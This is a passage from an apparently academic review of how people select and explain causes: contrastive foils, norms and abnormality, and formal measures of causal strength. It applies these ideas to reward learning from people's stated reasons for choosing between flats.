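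Germund Hesslow's version, from the 1980s, uses two "what if" tests. When a barn burns down, people blame the cigarette dropped in the hay and do not mention the oxygen in the air. Hesslow compares the barn with a reference class, such as other barns. A cause explains the fire if the other barns would also have burned with that cause present, and if this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first test because other barns contain it and do not burn.

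### Causes and enabling conditions

The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They assume that people judge causes within a focal set, which is the set of cases that the context brings to mind. For each factor i, people compare how often the effect occurs with the factor and without it:

ΔPᵢ = P(effect | i present) − P(effect | i absent)

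If the difference is noticeably above 0, people regard the factor as a cause. Suppose the focal set is 1,000 days in a forest. Lightning struck on 10 of those days and a fire followed on 4 of them, while fires broke out on 2 of the other 990 days. ΔP for lightning is 0.4 − 0.002, or about 0.4. Nobody can calculate ΔP for oxygen, because the forest had no days without it. Cheng and Novick call such a factor an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other focal set. For example, in a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, an oxygen leak could be the cause of a fire. Stones in the forest make no difference to fires in any focal set, so they are irrelevant.

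They tested the formula on 78 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one story, a farmer planted corn in several fields that got the same amounts of water and sunlight, but the corn matured only where the soil was still rich in nutrients. In another, dandelions grew in the open parts of a garden but not under the oak trees, although the soil and water were the same everywhere. The students knew that plants need water, sunlight and nutrients, yet 90 per cent called nutrients a cause in the corn story and 7 per cent did in the dandelion story. For sunlight, the figures were 12 and 93 per cent. Water never varied, and 84 per cent called it a mere condition. The answers did not differ noticeably between stories where rich soil or sunlight was common and stories where it was rare.

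These figures exclude the 11 to 17 per cent of students who had a different comparison in mind from the one Cheng and Novick intended, but including them hardly changed the pattern. A more important limitation for reward learning is that the students classified factors from a list instead of giving reasons unprompted. In another of Cheng and Novick's experiments, 88 per cent of the students who had not mentioned watering or fertilising when explaining why a garden flourished still called these factors causes when they saw them on a list. So people may leave some causes out of their explanations even if they agree with the formula about what the causes are.

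### Whether explanations follow the foil

*How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* (2015) describes an experiment in which people explained in their own words why an object floats in a liquid. With no second case for comparison, 35.5 per cent gave an explanation based on a contrast. Adding a contrasting case raised this to 64.4 per cent, and fewer people explained the floating by properties of the object or the liquid alone.

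A second case does not always have this effect. An experiment in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* (2019) found no change, and the suggested reason is that the question did not mention the difference between the cases. The experiment did not include a question such as "Why did the glass break rather than the steel plate?", which might have restored the effect. If the suggestion is right, showing a person two options and asking "Why did you pick this one?" may not be enough to get them to explain how the two differ.

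People also use foils that nobody has mentioned. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017) in which people learned to sort items into categories. When they explained why an item belonged to one category, they implicitly contrasted it with another, and the contrast influenced what they learned and how well they could apply it to new items.

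Focusing on one foil can also make people miss other patterns. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, point out that an explanation of why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will focus on differences between people, not between foods. In their study of 340 adults, people who committed to one such contrast were worse at discovering other patterns that also predicted the outcome. A tenant who explains choices between one pair of flats after another might likewise overlook something that matters in all of them, although the study did not involve people's own choices.

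### A contrastive tenant

The difference condition translates easily into a selection model in which every feature with a contribution above 0 is equally likely to be named and every other feature has a probability of 0. The tenant who took flat A would then name the rent, the commute and the balcony a third of the time each, and would never name fire safety or size.

This removes one weakness of the softmax, because the contrastive tenant ignores features on which the flats are equal, however many the engineers list. Splitting the rent into two features still causes trouble, because two of the tenant's four possible reasons then concern money.

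But contrast does not rank the differences that remain. Lipton acknowledges this, and notes that there is seldom only one causal difference in real life. Hesslow's tests do not rank them either. The contributions of all the features add up to 0.5 in favour of flat A. The total would be −1.5 if the rents were equal, −1 if the commutes were equal, and −0.5 if both flats had a balcony. In each case the tenant would lean towards flat B, so all three advantages were necessary for the tenant to lean towards flat A.

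Cheng and Novick's formula has the same problem when the focal set contains only the two flats. Every feature that only the chosen flat has gets a ΔP of 1, whether it is low rent, a short commute or even small size. The formula can separate these features only in a larger set. Suppose the tenant has viewed 20 flats and applied for 6. Eight of the 20 had a short commute, and the tenant applied for 5 of those and 1 of the other 12, which gives a ΔP of 0.54. Ten had a balcony, and the tenant applied for 4 of those and 2 of the other 10, which gives 0.2. The commute ranks above the balcony, but this ranking explains the tenant's applications in general, not the choice of A over B.

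One compromise is to use contrast to narrow the list of features, then rank those that remain by how much each contributes. Applying the softmax to the three real advantages alone gives the rent a probability of 0.506, the commute 0.307 and the balcony 0.186. These are close to the signed rule's figures, because that rule already gave most of the probability to the same three features. However, if tenants never name a drawback or a feature that is equal, the learner can infer from their answers how the three advantages compare with each other, but not how large they are relative to the contribution of the flat's size. It can therefore no longer calculate every contribution from a single pair of flats.

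### When the foil is not on the screen

All of this assumes that the tenant is comparing A with B. When asked why he robbed banks, the American robber Willie Sutton supposedly answered, "that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His answer is true, but anyone who takes it as a reply to the intended question will misunderstand him.

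A tenant who chose flat A over flat B may explain the choice by comparing A with their present flat instead of with B. Suppose the present flat is the same as A except that its commute is 30 minutes longer. If the tenant takes the question to be "Why are you moving to A?", they will name the commute, because nothing else differs. The rent may still have contributed more than the commute to their choice of A over B.

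A learner that assumes the wrong foil can become confident in false weights. Suppose it starts by giving two sets of weights equal probability. Under the true weights, the rent contributes 2 to the choice of A over B and the commute 1.5. Under the false ones, the rent contributes 1 and the commute 2.5. Both sets give the same total, so the choice itself cannot distinguish them. If the learner combines contrast with the softmax and uses B as the foil, it gives the answer "the commute" a probability of 0.307 under the true weights and 0.691 under the false ones. One such answer raises the probability of the false weights from 50 to 69 per cent, and three answers from tenants in the same position raise it to 92 per cent. But with the present flat as the foil, the tenant would say "the commute" under either set of weights, so the answers should have left the probability at 50 per cent.

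The learner can allow for this by averaging over the foils q that the person might have in mind:

s(j | w, A) = the sum of P(q) × s(j | w, A, q) over every q

If the learner gives flat B and the present flat an equal chance of being the foil, one answer of "the commute" raises the probability of the false weights only to 56 per cent. Averaging over foils also avoids division by zero in Bayes' rule. If B is the only foil, a strictly contrastive model gives the answer "fire safety" a probability of 0 whatever the weights, so the learner cannot update on it. With several foils, the same answer is evidence that the tenant was comparing A with a less safe flat.

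Besch and Gerstenberg have studied how people guess the foil, which the learner would need to know to set P(q). Their 200 participants read 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a warm room. One group saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and decided whether the questioner meant Sally instead of Frank, opening the window instead of leaving it shut, or opening it instead of turning on the air conditioning. Of three other groups, one judged which alternative could have happened instead, one judged which was closest to the actual event, and one judged what they expected before they knew the outcome. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and expectation (0.58).

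A tenant who has to answer "Why did you take flat A?" is in much the same position as the first group. If they have just compared A and B on a screen, B is the obvious alternative, and a learner can fairly safely treat it as the foil. This is riskier when the learner collects reasons for decisions people made in their own lives, where they could also have stayed put or moved to another city. Besch and Gerstenberg offered only three foils per scene, so their results are weak evidence about which alternatives people think of unprompted. They also found that language models were an unreliable substitute for human judgement. The best of the four they tested, Llama-3.1-70B, matched the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2 matched it in 10.

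Naming the foil in the question is simpler, because "Why A rather than B?" leaves less to guess than "Why A?". Basu and colleagues came close to this wording when they asked about the difference in preference between two drives.

### Explanations without a foil

Some philosophers doubt that explanations need a foil. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about a longer fact, that P is true and Q is not. Lipton replied that this would require too much, because people who ask the contrastive question want only the difference. On Temple's view, a person explaining why one barn burned and another did not would have to give the full causes of the fire, including the oxygen, and then explain separately why the other barn survived.

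A plain "Why did this happen?" is harder to fit into the theory. Lipton treats it as a question about what would have been different earlier if the event had not happened, and argues that it is often too vague to answer because an event can fail to happen in many ways. A foil makes the question more definite. Cheng and Novick find an implied comparison even in "What causes most children to grow?", where the foil is the few children who do not. These replies show that a contrast is useful and often present, but not that every explanation has one.

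Every choice has an alternative, even if it is only to choose nothing. If a tenant signs for the first acceptable flat and says "it's safe and I can afford it", the natural foil is taking no flat. A learner can include that foil in its average, but comparisons between flats do not reveal how much the tenant values having no flat, so the learner would also have to offer "neither" as an answer to some of its questions.

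## Naming what departs from the normal

Contrast narrows the tenant's possible reasons for taking flat A to three (the rent, the commute and the balcony) but does not rank them. An idea from legal theory provides a ranking by predicting that people name whichever cause was out of the ordinary. If most flats in the city are cheap and close to work but few have a balcony, the tenant would say "the balcony", even though it contributed less to the choice than the rent or the commute.

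### From legal theory to psychology

Judges often have to decide which of many factors caused a harm, and they often say they rely on common sense. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to work out what this common sense is. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, sorts their answer into two main principles. People single out as "the cause" either something abnormal or a free and deliberate human act. After a house fire, for example, they name a short circuit or arson.

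Hart and Honoré stressed that what is normal depends on the context, and often on custom. In one of their examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife is used to the ulcer and names the parsnips as the cause. His doctor regards parsnips as ordinary food and names the ulcer.

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, objected that many causes are perfectly normal. People change jobs for more money, more interesting work or a nicer place to live, and whichever of these ordinary motives moved Jones explains why Jones changed jobs. The parsnips would still explain the indigestion if the man ate them at every meal. This is a strong objection to the claim that a cause must be abnormal. It is weaker against a selection model, which requires only that abnormality make a reason more likely to be named.

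Hart and Honoré's second principle is that a deliberate act can be the cause of an outcome however normal the act is. This is of little use to a reward learner, because the tenant's deliberate choice of flat A is already in its data and its task is to infer what led to that choice.

Psychologists took up the idea of abnormality in the 1980s. People's causal judgments departed systematically from the predictions of the leading theories of the time, which held that people find causes by noticing which factors go together with an effect. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed the abnormal conditions focus model, which combines two tests. The counterfactual test is whether the event would have happened without the factor. The contrastive test is whether the factor distinguishes this case from the normal one. In a house fire, oxygen passes only the first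 test, while a short circuit passes both. In effect, the normal case serves as the foil when the questioner has not named one.

### Three kinds of norm

An event can be abnormal in different ways. In *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, Livengood and Rose describe three kinds of norm that the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe distinguished in 2009. Statistical norms concern what usually happens, so a lightning strike violates one. Prescriptive norms, including moral and legal ones, concern what people ought to do. Jaywalking violates a prescriptive norm even where everyone does it. Norms of proper functioning concern what a device is supposed to do, so a bicycle with a stuck brake violates one.

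Hitchcock and Knobe argue that only an overall judgment of normality affects which cause people pick. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, similarly treat normality as a combination of how well an event follows the rules and how much people expected it.

The best-known experiment on prescriptive norms comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, despite the receptionist's reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did. The two acts were equally common and equally necessary, so frequency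 cannot explain the difference.

But frequency may also matter. In 2009, Roxborough and Cumby changed the story so that the assistants did not usually take pens. Livengood and Rose report that participants then gave the professor lower causal ratings than in the original study.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested how proper functioning affects causal judgments with a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both did, people were more willing to say that the red wire caused the short circuit than that the black wire did. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019) describes a later experiment in which malfunctioning objects affected causal judgments in much the same way as people who acted immorally.

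### How one violation affects the other causes

In *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 court case, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Their violation of a norm changed the court's view of whether the seller was a cause.

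*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested this effect in four experiments with 540 participants recruited online. In each story, two factors led to an outcome. The researchers kept one factor the same and varied whether the other was normal. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the unchanged factor was the cause.

In the first story, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill either buys or steals the right half. In the second, Suzy and Billy use a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some emails, and Billy either has permission or does not. In the third, they arrive at an office at the same time and set off a motion detector, and Billy either has or has not been told to stay away. In the fourth, Alex wins a game with a coin flip and a roll of two dice. The dice must total more than either 2, which happens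 35 times in 36, or 11, which happens once in 36.

| Unchanged factor | Rating when the other factor was normal | Rating when it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Sue buys a bookend | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Suzy uses the computer | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Suzy enters, two people needed | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy enters, one person enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin flip, dice also needed | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin flip, either one enough | 4.27 | 4.46 |

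An abnormal partner lowered the rating whenever the outcome needed both factors, but made no significant difference when either factor was enough. Kominsky and colleagues explain this by the alternatives people consider. If Billy breaks a rule, people readily imagine him obeying it. When the detector needs two people, Suzy would not have set it off in that imagined case, so her part in the outcome seems to depend on Billy's misconduct. When one person is enough, she would have set it off anyway.

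In any selection model whose probabilities add up to 1, making one reason more likely must make some others less likely. Kominsky and colleagues' result goes further, because participants could have given both factors the highest rating. For a tenant, it would mean that a very unusual balcony makes the rent seem less of a cause, even though the rent contributed just as much to the choice.

### Judgments about what will happen

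Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, replaced the stories with videos and asked about events that had not yet happened. In the videos, two balls collided and one rolled towards a forked tube, which a paddle sometimes blocked. Each video stopped before the ball reached a goal. Participants completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by picking the collision, the paddle's movement or lack of it, the shape of the tube, or some other event. Before each video, they read that either the collision or the paddle's behaviour broke a rule.

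The first experiment had 275 participants and three videos, and the second had 359 participants and four videos. In every video, people picked a factor more often when it broke the rule. The odds were 2.7 to 14.1 times as high, depending on the video.

A third experiment, with 365 participants, varied the order of the events. Rule-breaking still mattered, but people also tended to pick whichever event came last. If this carries over to choices, a tenant might be more likely to name the feature they noticed last than its contribution and rarity would predict.

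### When one cause would have been enough

People's preference for the abnormal cause tends to reverse when any one of the causes would have produced the outcome on its own. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, Ozdemir and Walker (2025) illustrate this with coffee. Cooper enjoys coffee only with both sugar and cream. The office always has sugar but rarely has cream, so on a day with both, people tend to attribute Cooper's happiness to the cream. Diane is happy with either one, and people tend to attribute her happiness that day to the sugar.

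Ozdemir and Walker tested this with animated stars that sat on a music box and either spun or failed to spin. Participants learned how reliable each star was by watching it four times. One box played music only if both stars spun, and another played if at least one did. They also tested cases where neither star spun and the box stayed silent. When the outcome needed both stars, 78 per cent of the 51 adults picked the less predictable one. When either star was enough, 79 per cent picked the more predictable one.

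A second experiment, with 55 adults, used one star that spun three times in four and another that spun once in four. When either star was enough to produce the outcome, 86 per cent picked the more normal event. When both were needed, 67 per cent picked the abnormal one, which was not clearly above chance. So the preference for abnormal causes may weaken when the difference in normality is less obvious, although the experiment was small.

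The reversal is consistent with the results of Kominsky and colleagues, who found no effect when one factor was enough to produce the outcome. They asked about the factor whose own normality stayed the same. The reversal appears when people compare the two factors or rate the one whose normality varies.

There is at least one exception. Woodward (2025), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses experiments by Gerstenberg and Icard in which two balls had to pass blockers before they could knock a third ball through a gate. When both balls got past, people's choices followed the usual pattern. When both balls were needed and the blockers stopped both, either blockage was enough to explain the failure, so under the reversal people should have named the more usual one. Instead, they picked each blockage about half the time.

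Formulas based on the probabilities of the causes predict the two main patterns. Woodward also asks why talking about causes this way might be useful. One answer is that people name the factor most useful to change. Anyone who wants to light a fire in a forest full of dry leaves needs to bring a match, not more leaves. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, eliminating the common one prevents more deaths than eliminating the rare one.

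This rationale fits a person explaining a choice to someone who will help them choose again. If a tenant would accept only a flat that is cheap, is close to work and has a balcony, and balconies are rare, the helper most needs to look for a balcony. Naming the balcony would then help, even if the tenant cares more about the rent.

Normality seems to matter only among factors that made a difference. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock shatters it first, people name Suzy's throw as the cause. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which people's judgments about such cases did not depend on how common each cause was. A flat's purple front door may be unique in the city, but if it didn't influence the tenant, the theory gives no reason to expect the tenant to mention it.

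### Whether people are assigning blame

Other researchers think blame explains many of these results. According to Alicke's culpable control model, people judge someone negatively for breaking a norm, especially when harm follows, and this makes them want to blame that person. Blame is easier to justify if the person caused the harm, so people exaggerate the person's causal role. On this account, participants name Professor Smith because they want to hold him responsible for the missing pens, and the abnormality of his act matters only because it makes him blameworthy.

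Livengood and Rose describe a 2011 experiment by Alicke, Rose and Bloom on the link between blame and causation. Participants read a story in which a homeowner shoots a man inside the home. Some read that the man was a doctor looking after the house, and others that he was an ex-convict who had broken in. The details of his death also varied. Ratings of how much the homeowner deserved blame statistically accounted for the effect of the man's character on the causal ratings, which fits the idea that people judge blame before causation.

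Kominsky and colleagues' account offers another explanation. Breaking into a house violates a norm, and Turnbull would not have shot Poole there if Poole had not broken in. People might therefore see Turnbull as less of a cause even if they had no wish to excuse him.

Samland and Waldmann's explanation also involves responsibility, but it does not require people to distort their causal judgments. People may take "Who caused the problem?" to mean who is accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists explaining an event and fixing responsibility for it as separate functions of the word "cause". Sytsma and colleagues suggest that the ordinary concept of causation is partly about norms. If so, saying that the professor caused the problem implies a judgment about what he ought to have done.

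A study by Samland and colleagues (2016) supports a role for accountability. They retold the pen story with a bear, who may take pens, and a hedgehog, who may not. Both adults and five-year-olds tended to name the hedgehog as the cause. But Ozdemir and Walker report that when the hedgehog did not know the rule, only the children still named the hedgehog. Not knowing the rule gave the hedgehog an excuse without changing what happened to the pens.

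The main reply is that similar effects appear when there is nobody to blame. People name a misplaced wire, an unlikely roll of the dice or an unreliable star as the cause. Kominsky and colleagues also ruled out one form of the blame account, in which people give Suzy a low rating to clear her of a bad outcome. In some versions of the computer story, the deleted emails contained dangerous viruses, and participants thought deleting them was a good result. Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

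Defenders of the blame account can answer that people treat objects as agents, especially when a researcher tells them that a ball is "not supposed" to collide with another. In their fourth experiment, Henne and colleagues therefore dropped the rules and showed 211 participants five videos that established what usually happened. Half saw plain balls and read that physics determined their movements. The others saw balls with smiley faces and read that people controlled them. The faces made the collision seem more intentional but had no significant effect on which cause participants picked. Both groups favoured the unusual event.

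This is good evidence that the effect does not require an agent, but weaker evidence against an account based on responsibility. The faces did not significantly change how responsible the ball seemed to people, so the experiment did not really vary responsibility. The effect of abnormality may also have differed between the groups (p = 0.09).

The dispute was still open in 2025. Ozdemir and Walker think that theories based on imagined alternatives may explain adults' judgments more fully than moral theories do. Their results for children are harder to interpret. In the first two experiments, 61 of 64 children aged five to seven picked the normal star, even when the box needed both stars. Younger children in the hedgehog study had picked the rule-breaker, so a preference for abnormal causes may begin with moral judgments and spread to other cases later. But when Ozdemir and Walker used billiard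 balls, which are easier to understand, children picked the abnormal cause more often than before if the outcome needed both causes.

Woodward (2025) treats many of these judgments as sensible answers to practical questions, but also finds cases where people's answers do not fit the goals they seem to serve. Konuk and colleagues (2026) base their work on imagined alternatives because two mathematical theories that use them have predicted people's judgments well in many tasks. Livengood and Rose suggest that some version of both accounts could be correct. Blame cannot explain the dice and the stars, but it may strengthen the effect when a person has done something wrong.

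This dispute matters less for most reward learning than for a court, because nobody blames a feature such as a balcony. It could matter when annotators compare chatbot answers. If one answer contains an insult, they may name it because it is unusual, because it breaks a rule, or because they blame the company that built the chatbot.

### What is normal for a choice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outcomes such as missing pens, short circuits and games. Participants judged what had caused an event or what would cause one, but did not explain their own choices. Applying the results to stated reasons therefore assumes that people explain their choices the same way they explain events.

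If they do, the theory makes a prediction that advantage-weighted selection does not. Suppose that 15 in 20 flats are as cheap as flat A, but only 1 in 20 has a balcony. Flat A needs all three of its advantages to make up for its smaller size, so the tenant should tend to name the rare balcony. If the two flats were the same size, any one advantage would be enough to make the tenant lean towards A, and the tenant should tend to name the common low rent. Under the signed rule, the tenant names the rent 2.7 times as often as the balcony in both cases.

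This prediction uses the flats on the market as the standard of what is normal. A learner can estimate that standard by counting how often each feature appears among the flats the tenant has seen. If the tenant has seen only two, that is too few for a useful estimate, and the tenant will probably judge rarity from what they know about other flats.

The standard can also be the person's own habits. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, compares the American decision to drop the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 with the decision not to drop one on North Korea in 1951. The explanation is that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. Similarly, a tenant who has always lived close to work but has never had a balcony might cite the balcony to explain the latest move, even if balconies are common.

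But evidence about habits suggests the opposite. Livengood and Rose report a 2012 study in which Sytsma and colleagues separated what is typical of a particular person from what is typical of people in general. Participants were more likely to see a person's behaviour as a cause when it was typical of that person, while what most people did made no difference. If the same is true of reasons, a friend might explain the tenant's choice by the short commute because the tenant always wants one. However, the study concerned people's behaviour, not the features of the options they choose between.

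The standard could also be what ought to be the case. Suppose the law requires a smoke alarm but flat B has none, and this adds 0.3 to flat A's advantage. Under the signed rule, the tenant would name this reason about 8 per cent of the time. If prescriptive norms affect which reasons people give as they affect judgments about the pens, the tenant will mention the missing alarm more often. A learner built on the assumption that people name the largest contribution would then overestimate how much the tenant cares about smoke alarms.

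The same feature can be abnormal by one of these standards and normal by another. A balcony may be rare on the market, normal for this tenant and irrelevant to any rule. A learner could average over the standards, as it can over foils, but it would need data on how often people use each one. It would also need a way to measure abnormality when a feature varies by degree. As Woodward notes, most of this research treats a cause as either present or absent, whereas a saving on rent can be 20 euros or 200.

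People may not want to name a single cause. In Ozdemir and Walker's first experiment, 24 of 36 children initially answered "both", and the researchers had to ask them to choose one. Konuk and colleagues found in two experiments that adults also judge combinations of causes, and that these judgments depend on how likely the events were. Adults did not simply add or otherwise directly combine their ratings of the separate causes. A tenant who says "it was cheap and it had a balcony" may therefore mean that cheap flats with balconies are rare, even if cheap flats and flats with balconies are both common.

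## Measuring how strongly each cause counts

To predict how often the tenant will say "the balcony", a learner needs a selection model that assigns each cause a number, not just a general tendency to name unusual causes. Researchers have proposed several formulas for causal strength, a graded score of how much a factor counts as the cause of a particular outcome. The formulas are based on how the outcome would have changed if things had gone differently.

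*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a game of chance. One box holds 1 green ball and 9 black ones, and a second holds 4 blue and 6 black. Alice draws one ball from each box at random, gets the green and the blue, and wins. If the rules require both coloured balls, did she win because of the green ball or the blue one? The answer may change if either ball alone would have been enough.

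### Structural causal models

The formulas start from a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. In the game, the variable Green is 1 if the player draws the green ball and 0 otherwise. Blue works the same way, and Win is 1 if the player wins. The rules of the game supply the equation for Win:

Win := min(Green, Blue) if the player needs both balls

Win := max(Green, Blue) if either ball is enough

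*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) uses the same two equations for a forest fire that needs either both lightning and a dropped match or only one of them. The sign := means that the influence runs one way, so changing the balls can change the result, but taking away Alice's prize would not change the balls.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. In an example from Quillien and Lucas's supplementary information, seeing a wet pavement is evidence that it rained, but wetting the pavement with a bucket of water is not. The question "Would Alice have won with a black ball from the first box?" is about an intervention. We answer it by setting Green to 0, leaving Blue at 1 and working out Win again.

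The choice of variables limits which causes a model can identify. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a model of a forest fire with no variable for unattended campfires can never identify one as the cause. A reward learner has the same problem if its features leave out something that mattered to the person.

Quillien and Lucas calculate strengths only for factors that influenced the outcome, and treat identifying those factors as a separate problem.

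### Ranking causes by their most normal witness

Halpern and Hitchcock build on a yes-or-no definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl. The simplest such definition is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A, but this fails when something else would have caused B anyway. Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea, and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. Without the shot, the poison would have killed Victoria, so the simplest definition doesn't count the shot as a cause of her death. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore also allows a comparison in which Paula leaves the tea alone, where Victoria lives unless Sharon shoots.

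A witness is an imagined world in which a factor is missing and the outcome does not happen, which shows that the factor is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by how normal they are. A factor is a better cause the more normal its most normal witness is, and people call the best cause "the" cause.

If Alice needed both balls to win, the witness for the green ball is a round in which she draws a black ball instead of the green one and still draws the blue one. The witness for the blue ball is a round in which she draws the green ball and a black ball instead of the blue one. If probability measures normality, the first witness scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the second 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the green ball ranks as the better cause. If either ball was enough, Alice loses only when she draws two black balls, so both colours have the same witness and rank equally. The ranking therefore fails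 to predict that people tend to name the more usual cause in such cases.

A ranking also lacks the probabilities that a selection model needs, but it can explain why people who agree on the facts disagree about the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner's flowers that die in hot, dry weather while the neighbour fails to water them. Some philosophers count the neighbour's failure as a cause and others do not, perhaps because they have different ideas of what is normal. Two tenants with the same weights could likewise give different reasons for the same choice because they differ on what is normal.

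### Necessity and sufficiency

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) calculates a factor's causal strength from two tests. A factor passes the necessity test if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. It passes the sufficiency test if it would have produced the outcome even if other circumstances had varied.

They describe a procedure that combines the tests. Imagine the situation many times, with the factor present as often as its probability P(C) dictates. Each time the factor is absent, test for necessity, and each time it is present, test for sufficiency. The causal strength is the share of tests that the factor passes:

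strength(C) = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

When Alice needs both balls, each ball is necessary, so its necessity is 1. A ball is sufficient only if the other box also gives a coloured ball, so the green ball's sufficiency is 0.4 and the blue ball's is 0.1.

Green: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

Blue: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

When either ball is enough, neither was necessary, because Alice had the other one too. Each is fully sufficient.

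Green: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

Blue: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

People mostly imagine the rare green ball missing, which puts the weight on one test. The ball passes that test under the first rule but fails it under the second, so it scores higher under the first.

Icard and colleagues take P(C) to be how readily people imagine the factor, rather than its frequency. This may depend on what ought to happen as well as on what usually happens. They cite evidence that people imagining alternatives to an event tend to mention common or morally good ones. The same formula can then cover both the professor who takes a pen against the rules and the unlikely roll of the dice.

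Icard and colleagues' formula reproduces all three patterns then known from experiments, while none of the older measures of causal strength they examined reproduces more than two. The formula also predicted that people would prefer the normal cause when either cause alone is enough, which nobody had tested. Icard and colleagues confirmed this prediction in two experiments that reused the stories from Kominsky and colleagues' study but asked about the person whose behaviour varied.

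The formula also predicts that a cause's abnormality matters more when the other cause is abnormal too. Suppose the player needs both balls, and the chance of a green ball falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The green ball's causal strength rises by 0.48 if the chance of a blue ball is 0.4, but by only 0.08 if that chance is 0.9. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found robust evidence of such an interaction for both moral norms (1,000 participants) and norms of proper functioning (3,000 participants).

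### Correlation across imagined worlds

Quillien and Lucas use a different measure, which Quillien proposed in 2020. It is based on the idea that people look for causes that would bring about the outcome in many circumstances, because such causes are useful for prediction and planning. By this standard, oxygen is a poor explanation of a forest fire, since forests always have oxygen but rarely burn.

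The calculation again starts with many imagined rounds. For each round, work out how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, and average the results. Then rescale the average by the standard deviations (SD) of the factor and the outcome, which measure how much each of them varies across the rounds:

strength(C) = average effect of C × SD(C) / SD(outcome)

An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In the ball game, where the two draws are independent, the average effect equals Cheng and Novick's ΔP, and the whole expression equals the correlation between drawing the ball and winning.

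Suppose first that the player needs both a green ball and a blue ball to win. The green ball makes a difference only if the other ball is blue, so its average effect is 0.4. Likewise, the blue ball's average effect is 0.1. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for Green and √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.4899 for Blue. The player wins with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the standard deviation of Win is √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196.

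Green: 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.196 = 0.61

Blue: 0.1 × 0.4899 / 0.196 = 0.25

If either ball is enough to win, the green ball makes a difference only when the other ball is black, so its average effect is 0.6. The blue ball's average effect is 0.9. The player wins with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the standard deviation of Win is √(0.46 × 0.54) = 0.4984.

Green: 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.4984 = 0.36

Blue: 0.9 × 0.4899 / 0.4984 = 0.88

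Both measures therefore score the green ball higher when the player needs both balls, and the blue ball higher when either is enough. ΔP alone would rank the balls the same way here, but when the player needs both, the green ball's score would stay at 0.4 however rare green balls became.

### Imagining worlds close to the actual one

In 54 per cent of rounds, the player draws two black balls. If people imagined rounds in proportion to their probability, this would be the first alternative to come to mind, which seems odd when Alice has just drawn two coloured balls. Quillien and Lucas therefore borrow a rule from an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp of how people answer "what if" questions. For each draw, a person copies what actually happened with probability s, which they call stability, and otherwise redraws the ball:

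P(imagine a ball that Alice drew) = s + (1 − s) × its prior probability

With s = 0.5, people would imagine a green ball 55 per cent of the time. With s = 0.73, the value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's own experiments, the figure would be 76 per cent for green and 84 per cent for blue. The last column of the table shows the results of using these probabilities in the correlation formula.

| Rule of the game | Ball | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, prior probabilities | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
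|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Green | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Both needed | Blue | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Either enough | Green | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Either enough | Blue | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

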